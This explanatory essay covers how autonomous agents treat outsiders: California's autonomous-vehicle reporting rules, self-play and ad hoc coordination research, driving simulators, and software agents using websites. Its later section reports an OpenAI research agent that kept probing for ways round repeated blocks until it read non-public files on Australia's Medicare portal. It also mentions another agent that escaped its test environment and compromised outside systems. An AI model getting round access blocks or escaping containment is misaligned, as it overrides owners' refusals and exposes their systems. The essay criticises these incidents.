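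### What replaced disengagement reports

California approved new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies had argued that disengagements were a poorer measure of safety than others, because drivers often took over for routine reasons. The DMV agreed and removed the requirement to report them because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

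That is a fair judgment of the reports as companies wrote them, but the DMV could have improved the form instead. Khan and colleagues had offered their list of causes as a template and suggested recording whether the software had misjudged a car or a pedestrian. A form with those entries would have supplied some of the details missing from the stock sentences.

The DMV chose different measures. Companies must report them monthly, except for collisions, which have federal deadlines. The table lists the main measures.

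| Report | What triggers it | Information about the other party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | "Actions of other road users" is one possible cause |
| Immobilization | A driverless car gets stuck in a travel lane | Whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, but not who was in its way |
| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by 3 m/s or more, where the speed limit is at least 35 mph | The type of object the car braked for, its distance and the closing speed |
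| Collision | The crash meets the federal reporting threshold | The federal categories, which include "animal" |

These measures will probably reveal more about robotaxis in commercial service and less about near misses with people on foot. Immobilization reports cover both commercial and test cars, so they should show how often robotaxis get stuck in crowds or during power cuts. The DMV also told The Frisc that companies would have to report collisions whatever permit they were using. A collision that kills a cat could still fall below the federal damage threshold and go unreported.

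What companies must report about their test cars depends largely on what counts as a system failure. The DMV no longer lets a company leave out a case on the grounds that a simulation showed no harm would have followed. But software that misjudges a pedestrian may be working as its engineers designed it, and a company could argue that this is not a system failure. Under that reading, most of the disengagements in the old reports would not have to be reported. In the 2021 reports, disengagements caused by the limits of the design were about five times as common as those caused by faults, according to a study that Khan and colleagues review.

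The new rule seems to cover more than broken hardware or software, since its list of causes includes "actions of other road users". San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), told the DMV that the term "appears to be entirely subjective" and asked to see the reporting templates before the rule became final.

The hard-braking reports could have been the most useful for outsiders, because the company has to state what the car was braking for. The rule lists "vulnerable road user" as an example object type, so for the first time a near miss with a pedestrian could appear in the data even if there was no takeover or collision. Animals are not among the examples and would probably be recorded as objects on the road.

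But the 35 mph threshold excludes most of the streets where such near misses happen. SFMTA pointed out that almost no road in San Francisco apart from the freeways has a limit of 35 mph or more, so the city would probably produce no braking reports. It also noted that a pedestrian hit by a vehicle travelling below 35 mph can face a risk of death as high as 25%.

If the car in the Santa Monica collision had stopped just short of the girl, nobody would have had to file a braking report. The car slowed by about 11 mph (4.9 m/s), well above the minimum for a report, but none is required on a street with a 25 mph speed limit. The DMV also lists braking reports only for testing, and this car had just dropped off a passenger.

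The DMV set the limit because it thought unexpected braking was more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and because it did not want the public to mistake sensible braking for bad driving. Braking hard for a child is usually right, and a careful company could look dangerous if it reported every case. But the first reason mainly concerns the people in the car behind, and the second applies on fast roads too. Recording the type of object already helps to distinguish a sensible stop from braking for nothing.

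A description of what led to each braking event would help more, particularly in showing whether the car was going too fast for a place where children were likely to be. The DMV proposed requiring these descriptions from companies applying to expand their driverless testing, but dropped the idea because the descriptions would take too much work to write.

SFMTA proposed a narrower change that would require a report whenever a car braked because of a possible conflict with a vulnerable road user, whatever the speed limit. The DMV kept the 35 mph limit. It can still ask a company about an incident on a slower street, but only after learning of it from the police, a witness or the news.

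## Training agents to deal with unfamiliar partners

A self-driving car may misjudge a pedestrian because its software never practised with anyone who behaved like her. Companies can't let an untrained car learn by trial and error among real people, so much of the learning happens in simulation, where a program must control everyone else. The easiest choice is often self-play, which trains an agent alongside copies of itself. Its partners improve as it does, and nobody has to record how people behave.

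Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, where an opponent's mistake only makes the agent's job easier. In a shared task, however, a partner's mistake can hurt both sides. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives two small examples. In a competitive game, an agent that expects 3 points gets 7 when the human chooses badly. In a cooperative game, the agent picks the option worth 8 points if the human chooses as expected, and gets 1 when the human does something else.

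### Private conventions

Cooperative tasks often have several solutions that work equally well. Copies of an agent that train together settle on one more or less by accident and get little practice with the rest. In Hanabi, a card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own, agents learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable. A copy would understand this, but a human would think the hint was about colour.

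In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated two vehicles that meet in a narrow passage and need to swap ends. Either vehicle can give way, but one has to pull into a side path while the other drives through. Under convention A one vehicle always gives way, and under convention B the other always does. The table shows how often both got through in 100 runs of each pairing.

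| First vehicle | Second holds A | Second holds B | Second uses a priority rule | Second adapts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds A | 100% | 0% | 52% | 100% |
| Holds B | 0% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Uses a priority rule | 48% | 51% | 76% | 100% |
| Adapts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A developer who tested only matching pairs would report perfect coordination. If partners come evenly from both conventions, a vehicle that holds A succeeds in 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0% = 50% of its meetings. More generally, if a share p of all vehicles holds A, random pairs succeed with probability

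p² + (1 − p)²

If 90% of vehicles hold A and the rest hold B, 82% of meetings succeed. But vehicles in the minority succeed in only 10% of their meetings, compared with 90% for vehicles holding A.

The priority rule let the vehicle closer to the narrow part go first. Against vehicles with a fixed convention, it worked 54% of the time on average, barely better than chance, because it ignored what the other vehicle had committed to. Even two vehicles with the same rule failed in 24% of runs, when they were almost equally close and noise or delay made them disagree about which was closer.

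The adaptive vehicles keep both solutions open until they meet. In simplified form, each vehicle has a number z, which is positive if it leans towards going first and negative if it leans towards giving way. It updates the number using an estimate of the other vehicle's:

dz₁/dt = −d·z₁ + ρ·tanh(κ(z₁ − z₂))

The first term pulls z₁ back towards zero, and the second pushes it away from z₂. The other vehicle follows the same equation with the subscripts swapped. While z₁ and z₂ are small, the gap between them grows at a rate of 2ρκ − d. If ρ is greater than d/(2κ), even a slight difference in how the vehicles move will grow until one is clearly going and the other waiting. With d = κ = 1 and ρ = 2, the gap doubles about every 0.23 units of time. Each vehicle estimates the other's leaning from its motion, without exchanging messages.

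This method also lets two vehicles with identical software take different roles. But the perfect score depends on each vehicle knowing the other's destination and being willing to carry out one of the two solutions. Qi and colleagues defend the second assumption by noting that hostile behaviour is rare in traffic. However, a partner that isn't hostile, such as a dog lying in the passage, may also fail to carry out either solution.

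### Overcooked

The best-known demonstration that self-play agents struggle to cooperate with people uses a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a cooking video game. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens that are hard to share. One is a narrow ring, where the cooks collide unless they circle in the same direction.

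The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in groups of three that practised with one another. A third kind of agent practised with a model of a human player. The researchers recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained this model on half of the recordings to copy the players' moves. They trained a second model on the other half to stand in for a human in the tests.

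The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far lower with the stand-in human, and there they struggled to match an agent that simply imitated people. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because the stand-in was a weaker cook than a copy of the agent. But that doesn't explain all of it, because an agent that had trained with the stand-in scored much higher. The agent that had trained with the other human model came closer to that score than the self-play agents did.

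Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a human model outscored the self-play and group-trained agents in three kitchens and roughly tied the better of them in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually stuck to one direction and kept bumping into the human until the human gave way. Those teams therefore scored some of their points because the human did all the adapting.

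Some participants didn't want to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see how it would break. Carroll and colleagues excluded these games and some faulty recordings from the main analysis, 41 in total. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play agents fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Excluding them was reasonable in a study of teamwork, but of all the participants, these players were the most like people who don't share an agent's protocol.

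### Preparing for strangers

The most direct remedy is to have the agent practise with a model of human behaviour, but its success depends on how accurate the model is. In the two kitchens where the model imitated people worst, the agent trained with it did less well. A planning program with an inaccurate model often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. The human model also never learned from its partner, so the agent got no practice with someone who adapts to it.

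Another remedy is to train an agent with many different partners, so that it can't rely on a single convention. In a method called fictitious co-play, developers train a group of self-play agents from different random starting points, save copies at several levels of skill, and train a new agent to work with all of them. But if every partner wants the same thing, the new agent doesn't learn that a partner might want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. A player who disliked onions was trying to make tomato soup, but the agent kept adding onions, so the soup matched no order. The paper recommends including practice partners with unusual preferences, even when those preferences lower the score.

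*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains an agent on a set of deliberately different conventions. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, this agent was the only one of four to score higher on average than an expert human partner. Fewer than half of the 5,000 situations checked from its games with people clearly matched a convention from training, so the agent probably benefited more from a wider range of practice than from finding the convention people use.

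Other-play is designed to avoid arbitrary conventions altogether. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner the agent never met in training, without time to adapt first. In the paper's example, two players each choose one of ten levers without talking, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two copies of an agent trained by self-play might agree on the fourth lever and score 1 every time, but two agents from separate training runs would match about one time in nine and average 0.11.

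In other-play, the training program shuffles the labels of the nine identical levers for one of the players. The agents can no longer reliably coordinate on the fourth lever, but they can still coordinate on the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one of its kind. Each agent learns to choose it, so they score 0.9 even if they have never trained together.

Other-play works only if the designer can identify which options are interchangeable and if one of the good options stands out. In the narrow passage, the two solutions are mirror images, so the vehicles would have to choose at random and try again after a failure. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, they would have a 97% chance of succeeding within five attempts. Other-play also needs a partner who reasons in a similar way, and a person may choose lever seven because seven is their lucky number.

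Peter Stone, Gal Kaminka and colleagues set out the problem of ad hoc teamwork in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). The goal is an agent that can work efficiently and robustly with unknown teammates on tasks to which they can all contribute. To compare two candidates, a tester picks a random task and a random team that can do it, removes one member, and puts each candidate in that member's place in turn. The candidate whose teams score higher over many repetitions is better.

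Many ad hoc agents have a list of possible partner types and update the probability of each as they watch. Suppose a robot in a corridor starts out thinking that a woman is equally likely to give way or press on. People who give way slow down in 80% of the moments it observes, and people who press on do so in 20%. If she slows down in the first moment, the chance that she is giving way rises to 80%, and if she does so again in the next, it rises to 94% (0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04)).

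*CooT* (2025) trains a network to adapt to a new partner from that partner's recent moves, without being retrained. In its human study, each participant played with seven different agents in each of three kitchens, while Carroll's participants each played with only one kind of agent. *CooT*'s design lets people compare partners directly, but by the last few games they have had far more practice with unfamiliar agents than most people have.

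Language models start with an advantage, because they have learned from human writing how people usually share work and take turns. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested them in four cooperative games. They coped better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained by self-play did, but had trouble when success depended on what a partner believed or intended. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) described a contest in which language-model agents met unfamiliar characters whose interests partly conflicted with theirs. The agents did worst when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so current ones may do much better, but neither study tested partners that could not follow the game.

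### Self-play without human driving data

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) presents the best evidence that self-play can teach driving well. It should teach driving poorly if it reliably produces private conventions. The researchers worked at Apple, whose test cars had accounted for most of California's disengagement reports about mispredicted road users. They trained a driving agent in a simulator called Gigaflow over 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, without any recordings of human drivers. The training took under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors, and would have cost under $8,000 at the quoted price of less than $5 per million kilometres.

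Up to 150 road users shared each simulated world, and one network controlled all of them. To keep them from behaving alike, Gigaflow varied several things at random:

- **Body:** lengths ranged from 0.8 to 7 metres, and acceleration and steering varied too.
- **Priorities:** each road user had its own weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and stopping at red lights. Some drove cautiously, and a few drove against the traffic.
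- **Lapses:** up to 5% occasionally failed to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked sharply for no reason.
- **Traffic lights:** timings varied, and in a fifth of the sessions there were no working lights at all.

An agent could observe another road user's size, position and speed, but not its goal or priorities. It therefore couldn't count on others to stop at a red light or keep to their lane, which made a private convention much less useful. This is the remedy of training with varied partners on a huge scale, with one network controlling all the partners.

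Gigaflow used no human driving data, but people wrote many of the rules of the road into its rewards. Agents were rewarded for staying near the middle of the lane, facing the right way and stopping at red lights. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) count nine individually tuned rewards. They warn that an agent told only to arrive safely might do so in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

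The agent then took three standard tests without practising on any of them.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow agent | Best earlier result | How other road users behave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA | 94.7 | 88.3 | Follow programmed rules, with some scripted surprises |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 | Cars adjust their speed; pedestrians repeat recorded movements |
| Waymax | 99.16 | 94.3 | Cars follow recorded paths but adjust their speed |

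Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised one. They also ran a long test in their own simulator, in which the agent drove about 3 million kilometres between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But everyone on the road in the long test was a version of the same agent, set to put safety first, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent would handle unfamiliar road users.

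The benchmark results are better evidence because other programs controlled the traffic, but they leave a lot untested. Each nuPlan or Waymax scene lasts only 8 to 14 seconds. The simulated cars can slow down for the agent, but the simulations don't model eye contact or impatience. Pedestrians in nuPlan repeat their recorded movements whatever the agent does, even if that means walking into a stationary car. A pedestrian who waited for the original car will still wait when the agent drives at her in a way that would have made a real person jump back.

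High scores on these tests are also easier to get than they look. *CaRL* (2025) describes an agent that scored 93.1 on nuPlan with a thousandth of Gigaflow's training data and no self-play, so we can't infer from a score of 93.8 how much the varied partners helped. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a smaller agent in much the same way as Gigaflow. It scored 96.35 on the Waymax measure but only 17 to 29 on CARLA's longer routes. CARLA judges red lights and stop signs differently, which accounts for part of the drop, but an agent with serious faults can clearly still do well on short scenes.

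An agent can also overfit to the recordings it trains against. Cornelisse and colleagues trained driving agents against replayed human traffic, which does not react to what the agents do. The agents caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of the replayed scenes, but the rate was 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves, which do react.

### Adding a little human data

*SPACeR* (2025) describes the difference between how self-play agents and humans behave as one of the main obstacles to using these agents on real roads. It rewards the agent for behaving like a large model of human driving. *TerraZero* (2026) still trains agents without human demonstrations, although it uses maps of real cities.

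Cornelisse and colleagues wanted to find out how little human data would be enough. They trained simple imitation models on amounts of driving that ranged from ten minutes to 30 hours, then ran self-play with a penalty for departing from one of these models:

total loss = self-play loss + λ · D(human model ‖ agent)

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the agent rarely does what the human model usually does. Suppose the model gives way 90% of the time in some situation. An agent that gives way 80% of the time has a divergence of about 0.04, and one that gives way 10% of the time has one of 1.76. The weight λ sets how much the divergence matters.

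With 30 minutes of human data, the agent caused collisions in 0.7% of replayed scenes, down from 2.1% without it. The agent also left more room, gave way more often, and took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene instead of 3.8. With three hours of data, collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph fell from about 50 per 10,000 scenes to about one. But the agent trained with 30 minutes of data drove off the road in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% without human data. Agents trained with human data still caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of the 200 hardest scenes.

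All of the human data came from the car that made the recordings. It shows how a driver behaves around pedestrians, but the simulated pedestrians in training learned nothing from it about how people walk.

### Partners with no task in common

Nearly all the practice partners used so far have a destination to reach or a task to finish. Even Gigaflow's pedestrians are very small vehicles that steer like bicycles, gain points for reaching a goal and lose them for collisions. Given the simulator's range of lengths, only about 3% of its road users would be under a metre long, and none would be as small as a toddler. Toddlers may also sit down in the road, which none of the simulator's rewards would encourage.

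The crosswalk tests in Sisask and colleagues show how an agent can come to depend on pedestrians behaving sensibly. The agent stopped for 39% of pedestrians who were waiting to cross. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it avoided driving in front of them in 85% of cases, usually by passing behind them rather than stopping. That is safe if the pedestrian keeps walking, as the simulated ones always did, but a two-year-old who turns back for a dropped toy would walk into the car's path.

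Driving carefully did not fully protect the simulated cars from careless ones. Each car had a random penalty for collisions, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Fewer than one in five random pairs would include a car with a penalty below 0.1, yet such cars were involved in 49% of collisions. The other car's level of caution made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding collisions is a joint effort, which limits what one driver can do alone. If so, adding careless partners to the training doesn't by itself teach an agent to make up for them.

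Ad hoc teamwork has a similar gap. Stone and colleagues' tester picks only teams that can do the task, so it excludes anyone who can't contribute. The corridor robot would also misread a toddler, because it considers only two types of partner. If she slowed down twice to look at a pigeon, the robot would put the chance that she is giving way at 94%. Suppose the robot also considered a third type, someone who ignores it and slows down half the time, and started with all three equally likely. After two slowdowns, it would put the chance that she is giving way at 69% and the chance that her movements have nothing to do with it at 27%, which is enough doubt that it should wait.

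Some tests include a party that doesn't cooperate. CARLA has pedestrians and cyclists who dart into the road and don't react to the car, and they caused 20% of the Gigaflow agent's recorded faults. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blame the benchmark for these, arguing that an agent could prevent such collisions only through "drastic overfitting to this type of scenario". That is fair when the car has no time to react, but a driver can slow down beforehand where children are likely. Gigaflow gave its agents little reason to learn this, because it did not explicitly simulate parked vehicles hiding people from view.

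Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has long used a child-sized dummy that runs out from behind parked vehicles. The dummy follows a fixed path, so the test measures braking but not how a car handles a child who hesitates or turns back. The 3D-printed hedgehogs proposed for testing lawn mowers offer a similar starting point for tests involving animals.

A fuller test suite could give each outsider a way of moving that exposes a particular shortcut.

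| Simulated outsider | Behaviour | Shortcut it would expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toddler on a crossing | Walks, falls over, turns back | Treating a pause as permission, or passing close behind |
| Loose dog | Chases a ball and returns, ignoring cars | Assuming it will keep to its course |
| Hedgehog | Stays still in the car's path | Creeping forward until it moves |
| Child behind a van | Hidden, then runs out | Relying on fast braking instead of slowing down early |

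The tester could run every scene twice, once with an outsider who gets out of the way and once with one who doesn't. An agent that hits nobody in the first version but hits 30 of 1,000 outsiders in the second is relying on other people to avoid collisions. The test suite would also need ordinary scenes and a limit on delay, or an agent could pass by never moving.

The test would need very little computing. If an agent completes 3,000 runs without a collision, its true collision rate in that scene is probably below 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At Gigaflow's speed, 3,000 ten-second runs would take less than a second. Finding out how toddlers and dogs move near cars would take much longer, because nobody can run that experiment in live traffic. Until that data exists, a tester could vary the movements widely and keep some patterns secret so developers couldn't train for them.

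Whoever builds such a suite also has to decide whose losses to count. Melting Pot, which Leibo, Dueñez-Guzman and colleagues introduced in 2021, puts trained agents among unfamiliar ones in more than 80 scenarios and scores the trained agents by their own rewards. An agent that did well by pushing the unfamiliar ones aside would get a high score, so a suite with toddlers and dogs as the unfamiliar partners would need a separate score for what happens to them.

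## Software agents facing systems and people without an agent

Agents built on language models now book, buy and research things for people by operating other people's computer systems. If the other side has an agent too, a protocol such as A2A lets it state terms or reject a request. Most systems date from before such agents and have no way to do either. The visiting agent also has less to go on than a self-driving car, which can learn something about a toddler by watching her move. A clinic's old booking page looks the same whether or not the clinic minds automated visitors.

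### How an agent uses an older system

The most general method is to use the screen as a person would. A program takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, which replies with an action, such as clicking a certain point or typing a name. The program carries out the action and repeats the cycle until the model signals that the task is complete. Anthropic released a tool that works this way in October 2024, and OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025.

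An agent can also read the page's code, find the boxes in a form and fill them in directly. Or it can skip the page. Many websites load their contents by sending background requests to the owner's server, and an agent can copy those requests and send its own. This is fast, but the owner never documented the requests for anyone else's use. The agent also bypasses anything the page would have displayed, such as a warning or a limit on the number of results.

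None of these methods includes a step for asking permission. The server can refuse a request with a few standard codes, such as 403 for a forbidden request and 429 for too many requests, but it rarely gives a reason. A 403 could mean that the owner wants to keep the data private, or that a security filter has mistaken a harmless visitor for an attacker.

Suppose a clinic releases twelve appointments each morning, and its booking page holds an appointment for ten minutes whenever someone opens the form for it. An agent looking for the most convenient time opens all twelve forms to compare them, and for the next ten minutes the day looks fully booked to every other patient. The software allows this. The clinic's manager would have forbidden it if asked, but she had no reason to make a rule when she bought the system, because hardly any patient would open twelve forms at once.

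| | Owner permits it | Owner does not permit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System allows it | Booking one appointment | Holding all twelve to compare them |
| System blocks it | A blind patient's agent, stopped by a picture puzzle meant for bots | Opening other patients' records |

An agent can learn what a system allows by trying it, but it has to infer what the owner permits. The agent may be right that a block is a mistake, as in the blind patient's case. Getting around the block is still a bad way to find out, because a block that protects medical records can look identical. The agent could instead tell the patient about the block, and the patient could phone the clinic.

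The user's permission doesn't settle whether an agent may use a website either. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer has the same permissions as the customer. Amazon wanted such agents to identify themselves and respect its decision about whether to admit them. In March 2026, a federal judge found strong evidence that Comet had its users' permission but not Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of customers' Amazon accounts. An appeals court then temporarily paused the order.

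Perplexity fairly pointed out that Amazon earns money from advertisements that people look at and agents skip. But Amazon could at least announce its refusal and pay lawyers to defend it. The clinic probably wouldn't find out why its mornings kept filling up.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It publishes figures on medical spending through a public statistics portal. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the portal and read non-public files.

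The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the first public account three months later, in *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026). OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to do online research on public spending on medicine. The agent was repeatedly blocked but, in Albanese's words, "didn't accept no for an answer" and looked for ways around the blocks.

The Medicare portal was not its first target. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the portal, at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. (Albanese gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.)

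The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access. Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the agency's network, although the investigation was continuing.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for this and for unauthorised access to other Australian government websites, all during "internal training and evaluation". The company said the model was for internal use only and did not have the same safeguards as its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). That helps to explain the breach, but it makes OpenAI's decision to connect the model to live websites harder to defend.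 The websites' owners carried some of the risk of OpenAI's training and had no say in it.

The agent's best excuse is that it was looking for spending figures, which governments routinely publish, on a site meant for the public. A single error message might have been a fault, but repeated blocks, after another agency's system had already blocked it, were about as clear a refusal as is possible without a shared protocol. The agent could have reported that the figures were not public, and a researcher could then have emailed the institute to ask for them.

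### The delay and the government's response

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and alert the national cybersecurity centre | 88 |
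| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, so the size of that search partly explains the first 54 days. They also show that nobody was effectively monitoring the agent while it worked. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, quotes a security researcher who warns that organisations using agents without dedicated monitoring should assume they can't see such behaviour either.

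The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew. It then emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. The government took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office, but 83 of the 92 days had passed before OpenAI sent anything. Albanese called both the delay and the email unacceptable. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and the company conceded that it had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

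The breach was one of several. According to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, OpenAI had reported in July that an agent had escaped its test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In mid-October, Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical and took months to discover or disclose them.

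CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that departments had to urgently review the security of their outdated computer systems. This part of the government's response put work on the outsiders. It is easier to defend than asking pedestrians to carry beacons, since criminals could use the same weaknesses. But weak security doesn't give anyone permission to enter a system, and a small clinic or a village council can't replace its software every time agents become more capable.

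The other part puts duties on developers. The government announced in November that it would create an AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes 18 recommendations that the government accepted from its own review. One is to consider a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm.

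Existing criminal law is poorly suited to the case. Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access requires that a person intend the access and know it is unauthorised. A researcher who asked an agent for spending figures would probably have done neither. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

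Albanese called the direct effects minor, and the evidence so far supports him. A "failure to prevent" offence tied to harm might therefore not have covered this breach. The duty to report quickly would have applied and would have helped Services Australia close the hole sooner.

### Whether silence means consent

The Medicare portal blocked the agent, but many websites give no signal about whether agents are allowed. Since 1994, site owners have been able to use a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) to stay out of some or all of a site.

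Under RFC 9309, the internet standard for robots.txt files published in 2022, a crawler may fetch anything on a site that has no such file. If the file can't be reached because the server has failed, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits, at least at first. The standard also states that the rules are not a form of access control. They express the owner's wishes, and a crawler can ignore them.

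Search engines depend on this default because they could not ask the owner of every website for permission. Putting a page on the open web invites people to read it, and an owner who objects to crawlers can write the file in a minute. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a writer sued Google for showing stored copies of his pages. He had known that a short tag would prevent this and had left it out, so a federal court in Nevada decided that he had given Google an implied licence. Similarly, European copyright law by default lets companies mine works that they can lawfully access, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right, in machine-readable form if the material is online.

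The argument works for owners who know about the signal, as that writer did. It is much weaker for owners who may not, such as a village choir whose website was built by a member's nephew in 2012. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a federal court in New York refused to treat the absence of a robots.txt restriction as a licence to copy news articles, because that would shift the burden from the copier to the owner. The choir's lack of a restriction also dates from 2012, when it meant, at most, that the choir didn't mind search engines, which sent people to its concerts.

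Many website owners who had not objected to automated copying began to object when their pages were used to train AI. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains whose pages were in AI training datasets. Within about a year, owners had put more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in one large dataset completely off limits, but only about 5% of all its text. The owners who objected were mostly the attentive ones, so the silence of the rest is weak evidence that they agreed.

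Developers also disagree about whether robots.txt applies to an agent that visits a page for one person. In 2025, Google and Perplexity stated in their documentation that their software generally ignores the file when a user requests a page, as an ordinary browser does. That is reasonable if the agent opens one page that the user would otherwise have read, but less so if it opens 300 pages to answer one question, since no person would do that and the site's owner pays for the traffic.

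In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, set up new sites that barred all automated visitors, then asked Perplexity's service about them and got detailed answers. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken a user's assistant for a crawler and had attributed another company's traffic to Perplexity.

A missing file is decent evidence that the owner consents to what they would have expected from an ordinary visitor, such as reading the choir's concert dates, but poor evidence that they consent to something new that costs them money or locks other people out. In those cases an agent could look for the site's written terms or a contact address, and not go ahead if it finds neither and the stakes are high.

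### Bargaining with people who have no agent

People can also be outsiders in a market where agents exchange offers in seconds. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which language-model agents represented 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants and home repair firms. The customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them and chose an offer. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, and the researchers estimated that a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as a better offer.

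Nobody in that market answered their own messages, but the result is bad for people who do. Suppose two plumbers are equally good, but one has an agent that replies at once and the other replies after finishing with a customer. If the first is ten times as likely to get the job, the second gets one job in eleven. If the customer's agent collected offers for an hour before choosing, it would remove most of this disadvantage and find better offers that it would otherwise miss.

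Differences in ability between agents can also matter. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted, and the agents then bargained without further instructions. In the version whose deals people honoured, the agents agreed 186 sales worth just over $4,000. In other versions, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

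Opus earned sellers an average of $2.68 more per item than the weaker agent and saved buyers $2.45, or roughly 12–13% of the average price of about $20. People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 out of 7, compared with 4.05 for people with the stronger one. The participants were colleagues trading second-hand goods, so the stakes were low and goodwill was probably high. But people who can't tell that their agent is worse have no reason to complain or buy a better one.

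Neither experiment measured what happens to a person who bargains without an agent. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. In it, 216 people and two language models played the same trading game, and the people gained about as much overall as the models. But the people and the models played in separate games, and both models are now long out of date, so the study gives little reason to think that a person would do as well as a current agent when bargaining against it.

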